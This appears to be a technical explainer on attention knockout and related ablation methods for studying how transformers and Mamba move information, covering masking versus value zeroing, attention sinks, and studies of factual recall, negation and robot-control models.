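# Cutting attention-like information paths in transformers and Mamba: how the experiment works and what it can show

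## How tokens exchange information, and what cutting a path tests

A knockout experiment on a language model removes a path along which information can travel from one word of the prompt to another, then measures how much the model's prediction changes. Researchers use it to find out which words a prediction draws on, and at what depth of the network. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) described the method for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) adapted it to Mamba, a language model that has no attention mechanism. Interpreting the result is harder than running the experiment, and requires some background on how these models move information.

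### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. For example, Geva and colleagues use the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which a model with the right knowledge continues with "Apple". If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the prompt has five positions, from "Beats" at position 1 to "by" at position 5. The model computes its prediction from the last position, so by the end of the computation the numbers stored at "by" have to give "Apple" a high probability, even though the word "by" itself has nothing to do with the company.

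The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (48 in the version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied). Each transformer layer computes two updates for each position and adds them to the vector already there. For position i and layer ℓ:

x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here a is the output of the attention part of the layer and m is the output of the MLP, a small feed-forward network. Layers add to the vector at a position instead of overwriting it, so the vector is always the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. So once something about "Music" has reached the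 stream at "owned", it is available to every later layer, which matters a great deal for knockout experiments.

The MLP applies the same transformation to each position separately, so its update at "by" depends only on what is already at "by". Attention is the only component of a transformer that moves information between positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so at "by" it could only guess what usually follows "by". In a real transformer, any information about Beats Music at that position came in through attention.

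Mamba has a similar division of work. According to Sen Sharma and colleagues, a short convolution followed by a state-space model brings in information from earlier tokens, much as attention does, while a separate gate processes each position on its own.

### The mixing matrix

The step that moves information between positions has a common form, in which each position receives a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it can see:

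output(q) = sum over k of M(q,k) × value(k)

The vector value(k) comes from the stream at position k, and M(q,k) is the weight with which position q reads from position k. The layer transforms output(q) and adds the result to the stream at q. The weights form the mixing matrix M, which has a row for each position that reads and a column for each position that is read from. In the example, M is a five-by-five table, and M(5,2) is the weight with which "by" reads from "Music". Row 5 holds all the weights with which "by" reads, and column 2 holds the weights with which each position reads from "Music". Since these models process text from left to right, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so M(q,k) is zero whenever k is greater than q.

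In a transformer, a function called the softmax makes the weights in each row positive and makes them add up to one. A layer also has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own M, and it adds up their outputs. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads and therefore computes 144 mixing matrices for every prompt. (Mamba never computes such a matrix explicitly, though one can derive it from the recurrence.)

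An entry M(q,k) in one layer is an edge, a direct path from the source position k to the reading position q. Elhage and colleagues use "source" for the token that attention reads, but Geva and colleagues use it for the position that does the reading, so it helps to check which convention a paper follows before comparing its results with another's.

### Why a large weight is weak evidence

If M(5,2) is 0.6, it is tempting to conclude that the model relies on "Music" when it predicts "Apple". That does not follow, and the formula already shows one reason. The weight multiplies a vector, and vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds something of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 adds something of length 0.4. Direction matters too, since two vectors that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*,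 combine the three factors into one measure of how much position k contributes to the output at q:

contribution(q,k) = M(q,k) × (length of value(k) ÷ length of output(q)) × cosine of the angle between them

They then tested it in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by several measures, set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the models predicted text. With a good measure, removing the top-ranked tokens should make predictions much worse. Raw attention weights did worst of the four measures compared, and the full contribution measure did best. Attention weight and contribution differ most at attention sinks, which are positions (usually the first token) that receive a lot of attention but carry little content. Cunningham and Muça Cirone left sinks out of the main comparison, so sinks don't explain the poor result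 for raw weights. They also argue that sinks damp a head's output, so a token with little content can still have an effect.

A large weight doesn't establish that the model relies on the token at that position, for two further reasons. Later layers may not use the information an edge delivers. The stream at a position also holds information from other tokens. At layer 20, a large M(5,4) shows that "by" takes information from the stream at "owned", but that information may have come from "Music" several layers earlier.

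In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly using older and smaller models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the alternative weights did poorly on a further diagnostic test. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the question more directly by deleting tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises their results: deleting high-attention tokens often changed little, while deleting low-attention tokens sometimes broke the prediction.

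*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) also reports a mismatch between attention and causal effect, in a transformer for a number-theory task whose input positions are labelled with whole numbers. Position 11 was among the two positions that received the most attention, but not among the ten with the largest causal effect. Position 31 had the largest effect and received almost no attention.

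Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased the attention weight on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24% in four small language models. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, seemed to get worse in a 3-billion-parameter model, and showed mixed effects that roughly cancelled out in the fourth. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens but reported the lack of benefit at distances of 40 to 90.

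Weights still give some information about an edge. If M(q,k) is exactly zero, nothing passes along that edge, and a tiny weight on a vector of ordinary size can deliver only a little. But a large weight is at best a reason to examine the edge more closely.

### Ablation and transplant

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about model internals by the kind of evidence they need. Observing that a weight is large whenever the model answers correctly establishes an association. To claim that the edge affects the answer, a researcher has to intervene on the edge and check whether the answer changes. Neural networks suit this approach well because one can run the same prompt twice, changing a single internal number and leaving everything else intact. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann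 and colleagues, 2020) applied formal tools for such comparisons, which statisticians had developed for other purposes, to the components of deep language models.

Ablation replaces an internal value with one that should lack the information of interest. The choice of replacement can change the outcome of an experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish several versions. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the value's average over a dataset, which they consider slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Resample ablation uses the value that the model computed on another prompt.

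Cutting an edge is a zero ablation of a single term in the mixing sum. With M(5,2) set to zero, "by" receives nothing directly from "Music" in that layer, but "is" and "owned" still do. This is a much narrower operation than the one Cunningham and Muça Cirone used, which set value(2) itself to zero and so emptied the whole of column 2. (In a transformer, researchers usually make the cut just before the softmax, so the other weights in the row grow to fill the gap.)

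A transplant also puts in a value from another prompt, but with a specific alternative answer in view, to see whether the answer follows the value. Most papers call it activation patching or interchange intervention. Sen Sharma and colleagues give a worked case in Mamba, with three runs. In the clean run the model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", and they save its internal states. In the corrupted run they swap in Pelé, and the answer becomes "soccer". In the patched run they keep the Pelé prompt but insert one saved state from the clean run. They score the state by how far it brings "basketball" back:

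effect = (p patched − p corrupted) ÷ (p clean − p corrupted)

where p is the probability of "basketball". If p is 0.8 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the patched run, the effect is 0.35 ÷ 0.7, or one half.

The direction of a transplant determines what it tests. Inserting a corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the original value is necessary for the right answer. Inserting a clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the right answer. Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that, in the second test, a value from a late layer carries the results of all the clean computation before it. Restoring the answer with a late value therefore shows little about where the model computed it.

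Necessity and sufficiency are both matters of degree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a necessity score as one minus the ratio of performance after an ablation to performance before it. If cutting an edge lowers the probability of "Apple" from 0.5 to 0.2, the edge scores 0.6. The sufficiency score measures how much of the behaviour remains when a researcher replaces everything except the component under test.

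### Direct and indirect effects

The simplest diagram that shows the difficulty has four nodes: the source "Music", the relay "owned", the reading position "by", and the answer "Apple". One arrow runs directly from the source to the reading position. A second route runs from the source to the relay in an early layer, then from the relay to the reading position in a later layer. A final arrow runs from the reading position to the answer.

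The source's influence along the straight arrow is its direct effect, and its influence through the relay is its indirect effect. A researcher can estimate the two separately by replacing what travels along one route and leaving the other alone. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this technique, which is called path patching. In a real model, the relay need not be a different word. Geva and colleagues point out that information may already have passed between the same two positions in an earlier layer, so "by" holds it before the cut begins.

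Now suppose a researcher cuts either the direct edge or the edge from the relay to the reading position. What happens depends on how the reading position uses the two routes:

| How the model uses the routes | Answer after cutting the direct edge | Answer after cutting the relay's edge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route only | wrong | right |
| Relay only | right | wrong |
| Either route is enough | right | right |
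| The model needs both routes | wrong | wrong |

The first column of results shows whether the direct edge is necessary, and the second shows whether it is sufficient, since cutting the relay's edge leaves only the direct edge to carry the information. The last two rows correspond to what Heimersheim and Nanda call OR and AND circuits, and they note that both can occur in real transformers.

In those two rows, the effects of the single cuts also do not sum to the effect of cutting both edges. When either route is enough, cutting one edge has no effect, but cutting both destroys the answer. If the model needs both routes, cutting either edge does as much damage as cutting both. This is a general feature of such measurements, because language models are not linear, and *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) notes that direct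 and indirect effects reliably sum to the total only in linear models.

Most knockout experiments fill in only the first column. If the model answers incorrectly there, we can't tell whether the direct edge is sufficient alone or also needs the relay. A correct answer may mean that the edge was unused or that the relay made up for its loss. In the second case, the edge carried useful information in the ordinary run, but the experiment doesn't detect it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) makes the same point about internal features, noting that redundant pathways can make a feature look dispensable even when the model uses it.

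Saying that a model relies on an edge can mean that the edge contributes to the answer when nothing is cut, or that the model cannot produce the answer without the edge. Cutting the edge tests the second meaning directly, but only for the prompts and the kind of cut that the researcher tried. Whether or not the answer changes, drawing a conclusion about the first meaning takes further argument.

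## Cutting attention edges in a transformer, step by step

Geva and colleagues introduced the knockout experiment for transformers in 2023 and called it attention knockout. It makes a small change to how an attention head computes its weights, but a side effect of that change can make a path look more important than it is.

### Masking an edge

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every position. The score of an edge is high when the query of the reading position q points in a similar direction to the key of the source position k:

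score(q,k) = query(q) · key(k) ÷ √n

Here n is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax then turns each row of scores into a row of the mixing matrix:

M(q,k) = exp(score(q,k) + mask(q,k)) ÷ sum over j of exp(score(q,j) + mask(q,j))

The mask is part of the ordinary model. Its entries are zero where q may read and minus infinity where k comes later in the text than q. Because exp(−∞) is zero, those later positions get no weight. Attention knockout sets further entries of the mask to minus infinity. (Geva and colleagues use the letter M for the mask and A for the weights, so their formulas look different.)

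In "Beats Music is owned by", cutting the edge from "Music" to "by" means setting mask(5,2) to minus infinity. Geva and colleagues do this in every head of the layer, because any head could carry the information. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe the same operation for a single head.

Cutting an edge in one layer often removes too little. The vector at "Music" is still there in the next layer, and "by" can read it then. Geva and colleagues therefore cut the same edges in a window of consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. A window around layer 20 of GPT-2 covers layers 16 to 24. They measure the probability of the correct token, restore the edges, move the window up by one layer and run the prompt again. The sweep produces a curve, with depth in the network on one axis and the relative change in probability on the other:

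relative change = (p after − p before) ÷ p before

The relative change is the necessity score described earlier with its sign reversed, so a score of 0.6 becomes −60%. A dip in the curve at layer 20 means the edges matter somewhere in the window around that layer, so the curve can't identify a single layer. Neighbouring windows also share most of their cuts, so the curve may be smoother than the underlying effects.

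*Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses other sweeps to study a trained vector that stands in for a passage of text, masking the edges from that vector in a 32-layer Llama model. One sweep cuts a single layer at a time, another cuts every layer from the bottom up to a chosen layer, and a third cuts every layer from a chosen one to the top. Unlike a window, a cut that runs to the top prevents the model from reading the same source directly in a later layer, but it also disturbs the model much more.

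### Masking before the softmax and zeroing after it

A researcher could also set M(q,k) to zero after the softmax has produced the weights. Either way, no information passes directly from k to q in that layer, but the two interventions affect the rest of the row differently.

Suppose a head assigns scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three tokens. The softmax gives them weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If we mask the first token before the softmax, the weights become 0, 0.731 and 0.269, which still sum to 1. If we zero its weight after the softmax, the others stay at 0.245 and 0.090, so the weights sum to only 0.335. The table shows how each method changes the head's output, treating each token's value as a single number instead of a vector.

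| Intervention | Weights | Output if the values are 10, 10, 10 | Output if the values are 10, 0, 0 | Output if the values are 0, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 10 | 6.65 | 3.35 |
| Mask before the softmax | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Zero after the softmax | 0, 0.245, 0.090 | 3.35 | 0 | 3.35 |

Masking and zeroing give the same output when only the removed token has content. If all three tokens have the same content, masking has no effect, while zeroing shrinks the output by two thirds. If the removed token has no content, zeroing has no effect, while masking triples the output.

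The general rule takes a few lines of algebra. Let w be the weight of the removed token, v its value, and R the average of the other values, with their weights rescaled to add up to one. The head's output before any cut is w × v + (1 − w) × R. The cuts then change it as follows:

change from zeroing after the softmax = −w × v

change from masking before the softmax = w × (R − v)

Zeroing therefore measures the token's effect against no contribution at all, while masking measures it against the other tokens in the row. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) also shows, in matrix form, that masking before the softmax equals zeroing after it and then dividing the row by the sum of its remaining weights. In the example, this rescales the weight of 0.245 to 0.245 ÷ 0.335 = 0.731.

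I would be a mistake to treat either version as the clean one.

 

Zeroing leaves a row of attention weights that sums to 0.335, which standard attention never produces in ordinary use. Masking keeps the sum at 1 but increases the weight on every other token the position attends to. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares the two methods on long texts, where the aim is to drop most tokens while changing the output as little as possible. Rescaling the remaining weights, as masking does, can help when the kept and discarded values have similar averages, but it can also increase the error.

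*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) uses the after-softmax approach, which it calls value zeroing. To measure how much position q depends on position k, the method replaces value(k) with zeros while the layer computes its output at q. Mohebbi and colleagues keep all attention weights fixed so that the two outputs they compare differ only in the missing value. Value zeroing and knockout both block the edge, as Geva and colleagues write, but the table shows that the resulting outputs can differ by a factor of three.

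### When the removed token is an attention sink

The removed token in the table's last column, which has a large weight and no content, is an attention sink. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They explain that sinks form because each row of weights must sum to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant. The start of the text can serve as the sink because every later position can read it.

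*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has unusually short key and value vectors. The token still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), the sink forms at the first position regardless of the token, unless training always placed a special start token there. In that case, removing the start token removes the sink.

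Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show what this does to a head. If the sink's value is close to zero, then:

head output ≈ (1 − sink weight) × R

where R is again the rescaled average over the other tokens. The sink weight acts as a volume control. With a sink weight of 0.665, the head contributes about a third of what it otherwise would. Masking the sink before the softmax turns the volume up to full, so the prediction may change even though the cut removed no information about the prompt.

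Two experiments are consistent with this explanation. Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-13B predict a long book while it could read only the most recent 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens of the book and the most recent 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered. Fu and colleagues set only the first token's value to zero, which leaves the attention weights unchanged, and found a negligible loss of performance. Dropping tokens from memory, as Xiao and colleagues did, affects every layer and every later position, so knocking out one row in nine layers should do the same kind of damage, but far less of it.

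Removing a sink's value can affect a model's behavior. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a robot-control model whose start token has the typical profile of a sink. Setting that token's value to zero raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in another. Even a short vector can have an effect when many positions attend to it with a large weight.

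Some newer models handle unneeded attention differently. GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax denominator that takes up weight but has no value vector. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) finds that this term receives 34 to 48% of the attention in gpt-oss-20b. Fu and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4 as another model of this type, and Qwen3.5 as one that scales each head with an explicit gate. With a learned term in the denominator, masking a token still increases the other tokens' weights, but part of the freed weight goes to the learned term. The same cut can therefore have different side effects in different models, which makes results harder to compare.

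Researchers can also design the cut around the sink. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) switch off attention at a position by letting it read only from itself and the first token. This amounts to knocking out all the other tokens, but they chose it to keep the model close to its normal operation. Before the cut, those two tokens already received a combined 63.9 to 79.5% of the attention from the last position of the prompt in six language models.

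### The experiment on factual recall

Geva and colleagues took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) built for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each of its 21,919 records contains a subject, a prompt template that expresses a relation, the true answer and a false alternative. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the true answer and "Milan" as the false one. Meng and colleagues created the false answers to test methods for editing a model's knowledge, and the knockout experiment doesn't need them.

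The experiment uses only prompts that the model answers correctly. To find such prompts, Meng and colleagues let the model continue a template and checked whether it named the correct answer before any other capitalised word. If it did, they used the text before the answer as the prompt. Geva and colleagues used this procedure to get 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and 1,199 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). The results therefore describe how these models recall facts they know, but don't cover what happens when they get a fact wrong.

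Geva and colleagues made all the cuts in the row of the last position, where the model forms its prediction. They divided the columns into three groups. In "Beats Music is owned by", these are the subject positions ("Beats" and "Music"), the other positions before the last ("is" and "owned"), and the last position itself ("by"). Cutting the last position's edge to itself doesn't erase what is stored there, since the residual stream still carries the vector forward.

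Blocking the subject positions in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the correct token by up to 60% in both models. Blocking the non-subject positions in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. The two effects appeared in the same order across layers whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt, so their order doesn't simply follow word order. It was also broadly stable across window sizes, although a one-layer window showed no clear effect for the relation in GPT-2.

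These percentages are relative. In a similar sample of 1,000 prompts, Meng and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave the correct token an average probability of 27%. From there, a 60% drop would leave about 11%. The correct token might still be the most likely one, so a 60% drop doesn't mean that the model got 60% of the answers wrong.

Blocking the first position also causes part of the drop. Geva and colleagues noticed that this usually hurt the prediction, whatever token stood there. When they repeated the experiment without blocking the first position, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the non-subject positions shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. They attributed the first position's effect to a positional bias in GPT-like models, a few months before Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks. A sink seems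 the likely explanation, at least for GPT-2. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in such models to how they encode position, together with a bias in the queries and the structure of the keys. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink.

The 40% figure is an imperfect correction. Many prompts begin with the subject, so leaving the first position open also leaves one subject token readable. Both versions of the experiment show the same pattern, with a peak for the relation and a later peak for the subject.

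To test which subject token matters most, Geva and colleagues also blocked all the subject positions except one in GPT-2. The model usually kept its prediction if the last subject token was left unblocked, but the prediction typically lost 50 to 100% of its probability if that token was blocked. In the example, "by" would depend mainly on "Music". This makes sense in a model that processes text from left to right, because among the subject tokens, only the last can receive information from the whole name.

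### The three-step account of recall

From these and other experiments, Geva and colleagues concluded that the models recall a fact in three steps. Early layers first gather information about the subject at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pick out the right attribute from the vector at the subject's last token and brings it to the last position.

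Attention knockout supports the claims about when this information moves and in which direction. It shows that the last position needs direct access to the relation in earlier layers and to the subject in later ones. It doesn't show what the vectors contain, so the claims about enrichment and extraction depend on evidence from other methods.

Geva and colleagues used vocabulary projection to see what a vector contains. They applied the model's final output step to a vector from an intermediate layer to turn it into a ranking of tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the high-ranking tokens for the vector at the end of "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". They then measured the share of the top 50 tokens, leaving out common words, that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rose through the layers and came close to 50% at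 the last subject token. It stayed much lower at the other positions they checked.

Geva and colleagues used sublayer knockout to test where those attributes come from. They set the updates from either the MLP or the attention part of the layer to zero at the last subject token, for ten consecutive layers. Cancelling early MLP updates in GPT-2 reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that the early MLPs produce the attributes. But they measured the list of related tokens, not the model's answer, so a further experiment was needed to show that the answer depends on this enrichment.

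The attention update at the last position can be projected onto the vocabulary to check whether its top token is the model's final answer. The two matched in at least one layer for 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts and 76.7% of the GPT-J prompts. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the GPT-2 figure to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the non-subject positions reduced it to 31.5%. Giving the upper attention layers an early, less enriched version of the subject's vector also lowered the rate, by up to 50%, which suggests that the enrichment matters for the answer.

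Attention appears to do more here than copy the attribute from the subject's vector. The correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in that vector but first in the attention update. For 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose parameters linked the subject to the attribute.

The enrichment and extraction steps are less certain than the rest of the account. Vocabulary projection only approximates what a vector contains, and Geva and colleagues acknowledge that it is least reliable in early layers. The extraction step also leaves nearly a third of the GPT-2 prompts unexplained, although the MLPs produced the answer directly in some of those.

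### Where information travels and where it is

Before attention knockout, the best-known way to study factual recall was causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced to find out where a model stores its facts. It is a transplant experiment like the Michael Jordan example, except that the corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens instead of swapping in another subject. In GPT-2, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27% to 8.5%. Meng and colleagues then restored one clean state and measured how much the probability recovered.

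Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. MLPs contributed most of the effect there, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the prompt's last position, where its effect peaked around layer 32. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

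Knockout tests whether the model's answer depends on a route by removing that route and leaving the prompt intact. Causal tracing instead damages the prompt and restores a state to see whether that is enough to recover the answer. A state can hold the answer before attention carries it to another position, so causal tracing can find a strong effect at the subject in much earlier layers than knockout finds one on the path out of it. Geva and colleagues describe their method as testing where critical information travels, and causal tracing as testing where it is located.

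Causal tracing also barely helps predict where a researcher can change a fact by editing the model's weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that predictions using both the layer and its tracing effect explained at most 0.03 more of the variance in editing success than predictions using the layer alone. Geva and colleagues cite this mismatch as a reason to study how a model retrieves a fact, as well as where the fact might be stored.

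With both methods, the last subject token stands out, MLPs play the main role there, and attention to the last position matters in later layers. The studies differ on where knowledge is stored, since Geva and colleagues place some of it in lower MLPs and in the attention heads. The shared findings are encouraging because the interventions are so different, but both studies used GPT-2 and GPT-J on short factual prompts from the same dataset.

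## What cutting attention has shown in language, vision-language and robot models

Since 2023, researchers have applied attention knockout to newer models and to tasks other than English factual recall. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 use it to find out how a model recalls facts in other languages, why models get negated questions wrong, which inputs guide a robot's movements, and where a classifier reads the names of its options. The studies cut different edges and measure different things, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

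### Cutting what the last position reads

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, studied why a model often recalls a fact in English but not in other languages. They wrote prompts for 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. When it answered a Japanese prompt correctly, vocabulary projection typically ranked the English answer first around layer 21 and the Japanese answer first only in the last layers. Lu and colleagues therefore proposed that the model recalls the fact through the same steps as in English and then translates it.

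They used knockout to test whether information about the subject and the relation reaches the last position at the same depth in each case. Like Geva and colleagues, they cut the last position's edges to the subject, to the relation and to itself, here in windows of six layers. However, they treated only the words that express the relation, such as "currency", as the relation, not every word outside the subject. In a prompt that begins with "The official currency of", the last position can therefore still read the first token, so losing an attention sink there can't explain the result.

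Cutting attention from the subject or the relation to the last position caused large drops in probability in layers 10 to 20, and the curves looked similar for English and non-English prompts. Lu and colleagues conclude that attention carries both kinds of information to the last position in these layers, whatever the language. They report no matched control, so some of the drop may come from disturbing attention in these layers rather than from losing that information.

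Similar curves are also weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since different heads in the same layers could produce them. In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues disabled the five heads that mattered most for each type of fact in English. Accuracy in the other languages fell on prompts that the model had answered correctly, but little changed on prompts that it had got wrong. This suggests that the one model they studied uses the English heads when it answers correctly in other languages, and often fails to use them when it answers incorrectly.

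Models fail at negation even in English. Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model may well rank "frog" above a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues built 648 pairs of prompts with and without a negation, and counted an answer as correct if the model scored it higher than one wrong alternative. Six models with about 7 billion parameters got 92 to 97% right without the negation and only 45 to 58% with it. Yet adding the negation shifted the scores in the right direction in more than 95% of pairs. The models evidently processed the negation, so Zhou and colleagues looked for something that overrode it.

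The experiment used the sink-preserving cut, which lets the last position read only from itself and the first token. Because a head can still read from the first token, which acts as the attention sink, it should behave roughly like an idle head.

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the first token, 0.1 to the current token and 0.3 to all the other tokens. Cutting the other tokens raises the first two weights to 0.86 and 0.14. Since the first token's value is usually close to zero, the head now adds very little. If the cut removed the first token as well, the current token would get a weight of 1, ten times its usual share, and the head would add a large update unrelated to the missing information. But the sink-preserving cut removes all the other tokens at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

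In Llama-3.1-8B, making this cut from layer 17 to the top layer raised accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. All six models improved, by 8 to 21 percentage points. Accuracy on prompts without negation stayed close to normal, so the cut did not simply favour the negated answer on every prompt. The gains are probably somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues picked the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts they measured the gains on.

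They then cut attention in a sliding window of layers in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell sharply when the window was around layer 14, rose above its normal level around layer 17, and barely changed in much later layers. Replacing the last position's attention output with the one from the prompt without negation also pointed to the middle layers. They conclude that attention in the middle layers delivers a representation of the negated concept, while attention in somewhat later layers promotes the answer that fits the sentence without "not". The knockout results support which layers matter and whether their attention raises or lowers accuracy, but the description of what attention delivers is based on vocabulary projection.

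An edge can therefore reduce the probability of the right answer. Geva and colleagues could not have found this by counting correct answers, because they kept only prompts that the model already answered correctly.

### Cutting between groups of tokens

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cuts edges between the image, text and action tokens to find out which inputs the movements depend on. It distinguishes prefill, when the model processes the images and text, from generation, when the model computes the actions while reading from the results of prefill. The study focuses on π0.5, in which image and text tokens can read each other, and OpenVLA, in which each token reads only from earlier ones.

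The table shows the percentage of tasks that π0.5 completed in LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark, when Shi and colleagues cut the edges in every layer. They ran 200 attempts in each of four suites.

| Edges cut | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| From actions to images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
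| Between images and text, during prefill | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Between images and text, and from actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |

The actions of π0.5 depend on direct access to the images. Cutting the edges from the actions to the images lowered the score by 95.9 points on average. As a control, Shi and colleagues cut only the edges from the actions to the instruction, which lowered it by 1.3 points. In OpenVLA, cutting the actions off from the prompt reduced success from 70.5% to zero, while cutting them off from a newline token reduced it by 0.4 points. These controls show that masking alone doesn't break the models, but they are much smaller cuts, since images take up far more tokens than a one-line instruction. A random cut of the same size would be a fairer comparison.

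π0.5 does use its instruction, despite the difference of only 1.3 points. On the Goal suite, which tests whether the robot pursues the goal it is given, success stays at 96.5% when the actions can't attend to the text, but falls to 11.5% when the images and the text can't attend to each other during prefill. The instruction seems to reach the actions through the image positions.

On LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks, the prefill cut reduces success to zero, but adding a second cut, from the actions to the text, raises it to 71.5%. Success recovers without restoring the exchange between images and text, so the loss of that exchange can't by itself explain the drop to zero. More likely, the text vectors become so unusual without the images that attending to them disrupts the actions. With both cuts, the instruction has almost no way to reach the actions, so the images alone must often be enough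 to work out the task.

Surprisingly, most of the drop to 39.0% on LIBERO-10 after the text cut came from cutting the edges to the start marker and the newline, which carry no meaning. Cutting those edges lowered the score by 36 points, while cutting only the edges to the instruction lowered it by 7.5. This would be expected if the two tokens served as attention sinks, but Shi and colleagues did not test that. In OpenVLA, they did not cut the instruction separately from the rest of the prompt, so that model's fall to zero may have a similar cause.

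To locate these effects, Shi and colleagues cut single layers and centred windows of three, five and seven layers. On LIBERO-10, π0.5's success rate fell to 4% when they cut image access at the most vulnerable depth. OpenVLA's fell to zero at several depths when they cut text access. They infer that information flows through a narrow bottleneck in π0.5 and is more distributed in OpenVLA. The inference about OpenVLA is doubtful, because by their own criterion a distributed path should survive every local cut. Failure at several depths suggests instead that OpenVLA needs the path at each of them, or that it handles masking poorly.

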